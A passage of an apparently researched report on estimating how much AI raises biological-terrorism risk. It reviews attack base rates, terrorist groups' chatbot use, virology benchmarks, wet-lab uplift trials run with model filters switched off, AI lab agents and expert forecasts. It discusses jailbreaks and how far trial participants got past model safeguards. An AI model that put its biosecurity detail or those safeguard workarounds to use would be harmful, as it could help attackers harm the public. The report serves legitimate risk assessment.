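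He also thinks attempts at epidemic terrorism are probably more than ten times rarer than assassination attempts, mass shootings or serial killers. He uses the assassination rate anyway, because he suspects the public record misses most attempts. The estimate therefore depends on how many attempts the record misses.

### Attempts that nobody recorded

Even a successful attack can go unrecognised. Health officials at first blamed the Oregon outbreak on restaurant workers. Investigators established that it was deliberate only a year later, after the Rajneeshees' leader had accused his deputies. A plot that fails before an attack leaves much less evidence. American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated plots they stop, and they may prefer not to publicise them.

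Ricin gives some idea of how large the gap could be. The United States has about 0.3 publicly known ricin incidents a year, and specialists gave Righetti a figure more than 30 times as high for people intending to use it. The comparison is not exact, because not everyone who intends to use a poison attempts to, and the only evidence for the higher figure is the specialists' word. Nobody outside the security services can check whether the same factor applies to epidemic plots, but if it did, the rate of 0.01 per million would rise to 0.3, the top of the range he considers plausible for science graduates.

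Unrecorded failures also affect a forecast about AI more than an estimate of today's risk. Suppose that another 130 people had sought biological agents and failed without entering the Maryland database. There would then be 260 attempts and a success rate of 10% instead of 20%, but still 26 successes. A modeller who multiplied the recorded attempts by the recorded success rate would get the right number of successes, even though both inputs were wrong. But if AI raised the success rate to 40%, the same modeller would expect 52 successes when the true figure was 104. Many unrecorded failures would mean that existing obstacles stop more people than the database shows, so removing those obstacles would lead to more successes than the modeller expects.

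### Why so few people try

David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that anyone thinking about terrorism should begin by asking why it is so rare. For biological terrorism, the two main answers are that few people want to attempt it and that the work is too hard for those who do. These answers lead to different forecasts of AI's effect. A country where nobody wants to start an epidemic and a country where three people a year want to but give up would both have no attacks on record. If AI made the work easy, the second country would have three serious attempts a year, and the first would still have none.

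Trained biologists offer a partial test of whether skill alone produces many attackers, because difficulty deters them less. Their number has grown over the past 25 years, yet no biological attack in the United States has been deadlier than the anthrax letters, which supports the view that skill alone produces few. But the sample is small, because Righetti's 150,000 biologists amount to fewer than 4 million person-years over 25 years. Even if none of them had tried to start an epidemic in that time, a rate of 0.8 attempts per million person-years, more than twice the rate in his model, would still be compatible with the record at 95% confidence.

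Terrorist organisations are willing to kill, but most seem uninterested in contagious weapons. Righetti reports that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which would not spread to their own side, and that COVID-19 does not appear to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief from a Washington think tank, argues that this is because the groups depend on supporters, whom an epidemic would kill too. Failed experiments also waste their resources, and ordinary weapons work. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

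According to the same brief, cults and people who hate society as a whole pose more danger. People in the second group, whom the FBI now calls "nihilistic violent extremists", have no supporters to lose. Lone attackers may also have fewer people they want to spare. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that Aum or Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who posted bombs to American academics and businesses, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been more accessible in their day. For such people, difficulty explains the lack of biological attacks better than unwillingness does.

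Both answers are therefore probably true, but of different people. AI that made the work easier would change little for an organisation that does not want an epidemic, but it could change a great deal for the rare person who does. Righetti's model is about individuals and very small groups. But research on lone attackers has found that they usually choose simple plots, so even if a biological attack became easier, they might still choose a gun.

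### What extremist groups do with AI

Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge has found much more extensive use of AI by terrorists in Nigeria than earlier research described. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, described relatively slow adoption, mainly to improve things that groups were already doing. Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They told her that both main factions had set up specialist AI units, with training from foreign jihadists, and had used most of the well-known chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful bombs. One former fighter said that the group had learned from AI to send 20 men where it would once have sent 200.

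This is the most detailed evidence so far that an armed group has made AI part of its routine, but it is weak evidence of uplift. Juelich relied on former members' memories and did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities. She also did not claim that AI had enabled any attack that would not have happened otherwise. Some interviewees were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI was still conventional.

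Other reports support this. DW describes extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions on the messaging app Telegram. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving commercial AI tools rose significantly in 2025. Chatbot use also grew among the general public, so some of that rise would have happened even if chatbots didn't help plotters.

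Juelich thinks small gains can add up to new abilities. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, she writes that former members of an armed group credited AI with an important role in teaching them to turn drones into weapons. Other armed groups had already shown that drones work, and CSIS observes that terrorists usually adopt technologies that someone else has proved. No terrorist has yet shown that a contagious weapon works, which is one more reason to expect few attempts for now, but a first success could change that quickly. Righetti notes that terrorism comes in waves, and that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a rate averaged over 30 quiet years could be far too low during a wave.

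## Tests and trials of whether AI makes people more capable

Since Righetti's indirect estimates of novices' success, researchers have put novices in laboratories and counted how many succeeded. They have also run many cheaper tests on computers, which show less about what a person could do with an AI system's help but are much easier to repeat for each new model.

### Question sets

The best-known question set is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. It is meant to test practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the portions they took, while AI models available in spring 2026 scored between 55% and 61% without human help. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions in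 their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems.

The experts' low score is partly due to the marking. Each question comes with several statements, and a candidate gets the mark only by selecting all the true ones and no false ones. If a question has six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time will get all six right only about 22% of the time. Scoring 61% on such questions requires 92% accuracy on each statement. The newest models are still well ahead, but their lead is smaller when measured by statement than by question.

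A high score shows that the model contains the knowledge, but not that a person without it could get it out, recognise it as correct and act on it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a proper test needs to compare people using ordinary tools, the AI system alone, and people using the AI system. With the AI system's own score, researchers can also tell whether the people contributed anything or just copied its answers.

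### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports all three comparisons. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, and others could also use several AI models, mostly from the first half of 2025. The table gives the results for the Virology Capabilities Test and the spring 2026 models' scores. The last column converts each score into accuracy on single statements, assuming six statements per question.

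| Who answered | Score | Single statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 61% |
| Virologists with the internet | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% | 81% |
| Spring 2026 models alone | 55–61% | 91–92% |

With AI, the novices' score rose more than fivefold and passed the virologists', while their accuracy on single statements rose by about a third. A reader who saw only the first result might picture a much larger change in what the novices understood.

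Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

Only ten of the 57 participants answered the written and multiple-choice questions. They came from fields such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single long computing task. The comparison with experts is uneven because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

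AI made no clear difference on one of the eight task sets, where novices scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper the task was based on, so nobody had to search for it. They suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, which would fit Götting's view that a chatbot is valuable because it finds and assembles pieces of information. But some models refused to answer, and the novices' instructions were missing a section, so this result is less reliable than the others.

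On most of the task sets, the best AI model alone scored higher than the novices did with AI help. The novices evidently had trouble telling when to trust the AI. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without it. Misplaced certainty matters more in a laboratory than in a written test, because it can lead someone to spend weeks on a plan that cannot succeed.

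Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This doesn't show that the safeguards never stopped anyone. The study's percentages for this group fit a total of 77, but the study recruited only 57 people, so some people were probably counted more than once.

### A small laboratory study

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre. None of them had worked in a wet lab. Each attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five used only the internet, and five used the internet and ChatGPT o1.

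On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other. Staff had helped participants who got stuck, which could have hidden some of the effect of AI. With groups this small, a standard statistical test would have detected a difference on the first attempt only if all five ChatGPT users had succeeded.

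Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such tests make little sense for uplift studies, because people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They would rather have researchers watch people closely and record their mistakes. While preparing the study, they found that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Such observations help explain why AI assistance fails, but they can't provide the success rate needed for a threat model.

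Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, recommend choosing the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. They consider missing a dangerous effect worse than raising a false alarm.

### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory test so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned access to both AI models and the internet, and 76 to the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

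The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions switched off. The trial therefore measured what the models could offer without the restrictions that members of the public would face. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had no instructor or written procedure, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

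The five tasks used harmless materials to simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues call three of them the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, they registered completion of all three as its main measure, so they couldn't pick a more striking result afterwards. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

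Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than one that includes everyone, because AI may have affected who kept attending.

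Hong and colleagues also split the work into 22 steps to see how far people got. A larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final stage of assembling DNA. People with AI also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. AI apparently helped people start and make progress, though it didn't clearly help them finish.

Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between people. They estimate that AI multiplies success in a typical task of this kind by about 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and success in the core sequence as a whole by 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They estimate the chance that AI helps with a typical task at about 86%.

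These estimates are probably a better guide than the count of four against five, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial. Most of the successes in the analysis came from the easier tasks, so the 1.42 estimate depends heavily on them. If AI helps less with harder tasks, as the exception in assembling DNA might suggest, the estimate would be too high for the part of the process that stops most people.

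### Why so few completions leave the question open

If AI had truly doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have detected such a change only about 36% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

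With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 to show a statistically significant advantage. It would have been ahead, though not significantly, if one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two participants could change the result of a comparison this small.

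The trial was large enough for the success rates its designers expected, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the work turned out to be much harder than their pilot tests had suggested. Outside specialists had also been too optimistic. The Los Alamos study had the opposite problem, since most of its internet group eventually succeeded, which left little room for AI to help. A trial measures uplift best when few people succeed without AI and many could succeed with it, but researchers don't know in advance which tasks meet that condition.

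The Active Site trial rules out very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth detecting, which is well outside the intervals for both the main result and the pooled estimate. In Righetti's AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to produce a virus. A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives a range from about 10 fewer to about 7 more per 100, so mid-2025 models probably did not help these participants that much in these conditions.

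The trial's estimates can replace the invented result in Righetti's model. If AI multiplies laboratory success by 1.32 for both groups of novices, the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 0.17% a year. If it multiplies success by 2.35, the top of the trial's interval, the chance rises to about 0.20%. Raising science graduates' success to 11%, as Righetti did, gives 0.47%. These calculations assume that AI does not help biologists or make anyone more willing to attack, and the trial could not test either assumption.

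Nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence, and five of those nine had no AI. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that people should not dismiss the fact that any novices managed to make a virus. The result is relevant to the baseline success rate as well as to uplift. His model assumes that 1% of science graduates could succeed today, whereas 6.6% of the internet group, which had no AI, completed the core sequence. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials and simplified some of the work. Participants also did the tasks separately, without having to combine them into a single project.

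Other conditions may have made the participants less successful than a determined attacker. They worked half days for eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home. Righetti estimates that most successes among science graduates come from people who keep going for at least a year, and an eight-week trial is too short to observe those successes. A real attacker might also want AI's help obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the trial did not cover. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

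### Missing skill or wrong advice

The AI group may have struggled because a chatbot can't teach hands-on skill, in which case better chatbots may not help much, or because the chatbots gave bad advice, a problem that newer models may already have partly fixed. The results of a trial with today's models could differ depending on which problem mattered more in 2025.

Some of the evidence supports the first explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see how the work was done. Heavy AI users did no better at growing cells than light users. But more than half of the internet group grew cells without a teacher, even though the task was supposed to depend strongly on tacit knowledge.

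Assembling DNA caused more trouble, often because of the models' advice. Participants had to choose materials before they could begin, and Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently recommended the wrong ones. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

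In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and that a newer model made correct recommendations where an older one had made wrong ones.

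This makes the trial's result less reassuring, because some of the errors that held people back may no longer occur. But it doesn't show how many more people would finish with a 2026 model. Someone who receives the right advice must still understand it and carry it out, and may then fail at a later step that few people reached in 2025. The outcome also depends on whether novices know what to ask, because the question limits how relevant a model's advice can be.

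Only another trial can measure the combined effect. Active Site planned a follow-up for later in 2026, but as of October no wet-lab trial with that year's models appears to have reported results. According to Hindustan Times, four new leading models came out in the six months between the end of the first trial and its publication, so by the time a trial is published, people have partly stopped using the models it tested. GovAI suggests running a trial about every six months, and thinks that finding skilled people to organise them is a bigger obstacle than cost.

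Vaccaro and colleagues propose filling the gaps with a formula that predicts uplift from a model's scores on question sets. Researchers would fit the formula to past trials and run a new trial when the prediction crossed a danger threshold. The idea is sensible, but fitting the formula takes many trials, and only one laboratory trial of any size exists. The two February 2026 studies show how far such a formula might go wrong. Models of roughly the same generation multiplied novices' accuracy in computer-based tasks by about 3.5, but their success in the laboratory by perhaps 1.4.

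### People who already have training

Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when the help is bad. Her argument is strongest for novices and weaker for biologists working slightly outside their speciality, who know enough to suspect a bad answer but could still save time by using a model.

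Anthropic has tested how well people with doctorates can plan complex virology experiments. Hindustan Times reports that those using Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better plans than those with only the internet, but every plan still contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage users who proposed unworkable ideas, and one evaluator said that some of Mythos's suggestions "would actually guarantee failure".

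Planning tests of this kind can show that AI saves experts time and improves what they write, but not whether experts would spot the remaining errors once an experiment started going wrong, as good experimenters often do. This is a serious gap for a threat model. In Righetti's baseline, trained biologists account for about three quarters of the chance of an epidemic, and no published trial has tested his assumption that AI would double their success in the laboratory.

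Torres says the field lacks good data on whether AI makes more difference for experienced biologists or for people who are unusually good at using AI. METR and GovAI both expect trials with experts to be harder to run. Experts are scarcer and costlier to recruit than students. Many would also succeed at simple tasks without AI, so a useful trial would have to give them harder work, which is likely to be slower and more sensitive.

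### AI agents in biology

An AI agent can do some of the work itself, so its usefulness depends less on how well the user follows advice. In physical tests for *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents, a language model wrote the programs that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. All three runs produced the intended result. The model's first programs contained errors, which it corrected after seeing the error messages.

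Three runs of one routine procedure are a small sample, but they show that software can take over some steps that a novice would otherwise have to learn to do by hand. The runs leave open whether a novice could obtain such a robot, set it up or complete a longer project with it. The Active Site participants had no such help, so their results don't show what AI and laboratory automation could do together.

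Agents might also run biological design tools for people who find them too difficult. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested the early stages of such use. They asked agents based on seven leading language models to choose a suitable tool for a given purpose, and then carry out simple tasks with two such tools.

Many of the agents answered about 80% of the simpler questions correctly. All of them did worse when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what it required. Most could not operate the tools correctly every time, and they often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help, which suggests even a knowledgeable user could find it hard to predict what an agent needs to know.

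Lee and colleagues conclude that agents may make the tools easier for non-experts to use, and they call for further testing. Their study measured the agents alone, so it does not directly estimate uplift, which would require comparing people with and without agents. All of the tasks were also done on a computer, where a tool's output is only a prediction until somebody tests it.

### What design tools can and cannot do

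The National Academies' March 2025 report gave two reasons for doubting that design tools could soon produce a new human virus. The first was a shortage of data. AI models learned to predict protein shapes from a large public collection of measured shapes that scientists built over decades. No comparable collection links viral genomes to complex traits such as how easily a virus spreads between people, so a model has little data to learn the connection from. The second reason was the difficulty of turning a design into a physical product.

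The AI-designed viruses described in RAND's podcast count against part of the first argument, because they show that a model can produce a complete, working genome, at least for viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are among the simplest known, and researchers can grow them quickly and test many designs safely. Nobody has shown that the same method works for a virus that infects humans, which would face a much more complicated host and its immune system.

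The experiment also did not test whether an AI model can choose how readily a virus spreads in a population or how severe an illness it causes, which is a different ability from making a working virus. The result therefore does not justify raising a threat model's figures for take-off or deaths. The National Academies' point about data still applies to those traits, although it could weaken as researchers collect more data.

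The second argument has held up better. Specialists with a working laboratory made and tested the bacterial viruses, and the experiment was not designed to show whether anyone else could do the same. Robots and better advice may gradually make the physical work easier, which would matter more for people who have a design but can't make it than for teams that already have the skills. For now, the evidence on design tools is mostly about what experts can achieve, and it provides no success rate for a model of attacks by novices.

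### How the early criticism has aged

In their 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues judged that research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and openness. On the evidence available then, they saw no immediate risk from language models or design tools. Much of that evidence came from question sets and written plans. The two best-known studies comparing people with and without AI, by RAND and OpenAI, had found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but neither included laboratory work.

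Active Site's trial addresses much of the criticism of methods. It had a fair comparison group, a main measure fixed in advance, and judges who did not know which group they were judging. Hong and colleagues also published enough detail for others to find the trial's weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

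In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that many existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had too few participants, lacked comparison groups or used methods too different for their results to be compared. Companies often publish only a short summary of their results, so outsiders can't check how much help participants received or how judges marked their work.

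The conclusion that there was no immediate risk has held up less well than the criticism of methods, because it was about models that newer ones have surpassed. Models now score well above experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and novices with AI can match the experts. Laboratory results have not contradicted the conclusion as these scores have. The only large trial found at most a modest benefit from AI, though it used models from mid-2025.

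Of the evidence Peppin and colleagues asked for, later work has provided the least about the whole chain. Researchers have tested knowledge, planning and some laboratory skills, mostly in separate studies with different participants. No published trial has followed people from an initial idea to a finished agent, and an ethical one would have to stop well short of that. Hindustan Times notes that making the components of a weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the 1972 convention. Even a much larger trial with the newest models would therefore have to use harmless substitutes, and someone would still have to judge how well success with those predicts success with a dangerous agent.

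## Expert forecasts as evidence

No trial can measure how many people want to start an epidemic, or how well a government would cope with one, so modellers ask people for probabilities. They also use judgement where they have data. Righetti, for example, labels nearly all of his final estimates "subjective judgement", including those that start from official statistics.

### How an elicitation works

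An expert elicitation begins by defining an event precisely enough that an outsider could later tell whether it happened. Participants then give their estimates separately, usually with reasons. In a Delphi study, a standard format, the organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Everyone then revises their answers, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

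People tend to be too sure of their estimates. To counter this, Murray and colleagues use a four-step routine from the IDEA protocol. In the usual version, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and then the chance that the true value lies within the range. Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate, because few people have a feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%. For comparison, Righetti told his reviewers that about one person in 140 worldwide is a millionaire and about one American in 60,000 is a neurosurgeon.

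Organisers often report the median, or middle answer, because a single extreme answer can't move it far.

### The 2025 study

The largest survey of forecasts about AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025. The institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and wet-lab research.

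The median specialist put the chance at 0.3%. The institute then listed 13 abilities that AI might show in early 2026 and asked for a new estimate assuming each one. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and some of the other abilities raised it by a similar amount. The institute says the superforecasters' results were similar.

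Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, when the institute and SecureBio compared them. This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI matches the team, can give AI at most a one-in-five chance of matching it, because a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Their 1.5% is an estimate for a world they think is unlikely, where AI has also advanced much faster than expected in other ways, and some of the increase may come from those other advances. On learning that AI had already matched the team, they could reasonably conclude that the risk was higher than they had thought, or that the test was a weaker sign of danger.

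When participants imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median specialist's estimate rose to 1.25%. The institute then asked them to imagine two safeguards as well. AI companies would keep the weights of leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and block "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round a model's rules. Major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers and orders. With both safeguards in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase.

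That forecast assumes that the protections exist and cover the relevant models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can use and adapt openly released models in private, beyond the reach of regulators. The 0.4% would not apply if such models had the same abilities as the protected ones.

The institute's chart gives 95% confidence intervals for the medians. These show how much the median might change with a different sample of specialists, not how much the specialists disagree. For example, the answers that Righetti treated as an upper bound on science graduates' willingness to attack differed by a factor of 10,000.

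### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial offered something rare in this field, a question that would soon have an answer. Before anyone knew the result, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions:

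| | Internet only | AI and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters' predictions came closest to both success rates. Virologists predicted that more than four times as many novices would succeed without AI as actually did, and biosecurity specialists' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant, but the same order appeared in more than three quarters of Parry and colleagues' random resamplings.

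The ratio between the two success rates also matters for a threat model, and the virologists forecast it more accurately. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The trial's raw ratio was 0.79, and its later estimate from all five tasks was 1.32 for the core sequence. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the result is a reason not to dismiss the virologists' forecasts.

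Parry and colleagues also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of respondents answered 0.005% or less and a quarter answered 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a somewhat lower median of 0.18%, but they also disagreed widely, which suggests that knowing what novices can do in a laboratory does little to settle the size of the overall risk.

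The median specialist in the earlier study put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the team of virologists. AI had already done so by the time of this survey, yet the new respondents put the risk of a more broadly defined event at 0.3%. They were a different group, and some may not have known about o3's score, but the comparison is another reason not to treat 1.5% as the current risk.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result. 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a small change given that the AI group's success rate was a fifth of what the median respondent had predicted. The small change would make sense if respondents thought that novices' skill was a minor part of the risk, or that models in 2028 would be much better than those in the trial.

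The institute also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 5% of novices succeeded without AI and 25% with it, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, roughly twice the original 0.3%. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median was 1.3%. In Righetti's model, multiplying the laboratory success of both groups of novices by five, and changing nothing else, also doubles the chance of an epidemic, from 0.15% to 0.30% a year. The risk in his model rises less than fivefold because trained biologists account for most of today's risk, and the respondents' figure also includes accidents and attacks by states.

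Most respondents did not expect an uplift that large. Their median prediction for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the predictions for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, which reflects how closely people agreed after seeing the same result and one another's forecasts. That range is too narrow as a forecast of one trial, because with 77 people in the group and a true success rate of 7%, chance alone would produce a result below 4% or above 10% more than a third of the time.

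### Longer-range forecasts

In 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The 89 superforecasters and the 14 specialists in biological risk gave very different answers to some questions, according to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Median forecast | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
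| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 3% | 0.8% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction, by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Number of biological attacks killing over 1,000 people, by 2050 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0 | 0.19 |

The figures for attacks are sums of separate medians for states and other attackers. The specialists thought it more likely than the superforecasters did that an engineered pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity, yet the specialists' median for attacks killing 100,000 people was zero. Williams suggests that respondents may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, or that the specialists had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. The different end dates may also explain part of the gap. Only seven of the 14 specialists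 completed the final survey on catastrophes, so a few people could have changed the median a lot.

Those specialists were also an unusual group. Eight were graduate students, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations worried about human extinction. Williams warns against treating them as representative of the field.

Recent panels on AI have been larger, but their published results don't isolate biology. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The study puts weapons and cyberattacks in one category. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that a financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

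The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Respondents mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure most often, and deliberate weaponisation less often. Using the 62% as a forecast of biological attack would badly overstate the panel's view of that risk.

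Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These figures also cover every kind of AI catastrophe, but many of the respondents' reasons concern society's ability to react, which makes them relevant to biology.

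### What respondents assumed about society's response

Whether an outbreak kills 100,000 people depends partly on how society responds. The conditions the institute reports from its 2025 study cover what AI can do and how to stop people misusing it, but not faster detection, better hospitals or a quicker vaccine. Respondents therefore had to make their own assumptions about the response, and the median forecast combines those assumptions.

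The 2022 tournament included questions about a new disease surveillance system and the uptake of mRNA vaccines. These were separate forecasts, so they don't show how much respondents thought either would reduce the risk. Forecasters also had to guess which policies governments would adopt, which Williams considers a limitation. Williams suggests asking them to estimate the risk under different policies instead.

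The following invented answers show what a single question can hide.

| Respondent | Chance of a release in a year | Chance that a release kills 100,000 | Answer to the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 10% | 0.3% |
| B | 0.5% | 60% | 0.3% |
| C | 3% | 60% | 1.8% |

A expects six times as many releases as B but much better containment, so their final estimates are similar. A and C have the same view of attackers and accidents, and their estimates differ only because they disagree about what follows a release. An analyst who saw only the last column might mistake this for a disagreement about AI and terrorism and spend months trying to settle it. The respondents would also disagree about what to do. If a country could ensure that no more than 10% of releases killed 100,000 people, B's estimate would fall to 0.05% and C's to 0.3%, while A's would stay the same.

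Respondents bring different assumptions. One of Righetti's reviewers thought a vaccine might arrive faster than before if scientists knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start. Another complained that the model left out social and economic conditions. In the 2026 survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid AI progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

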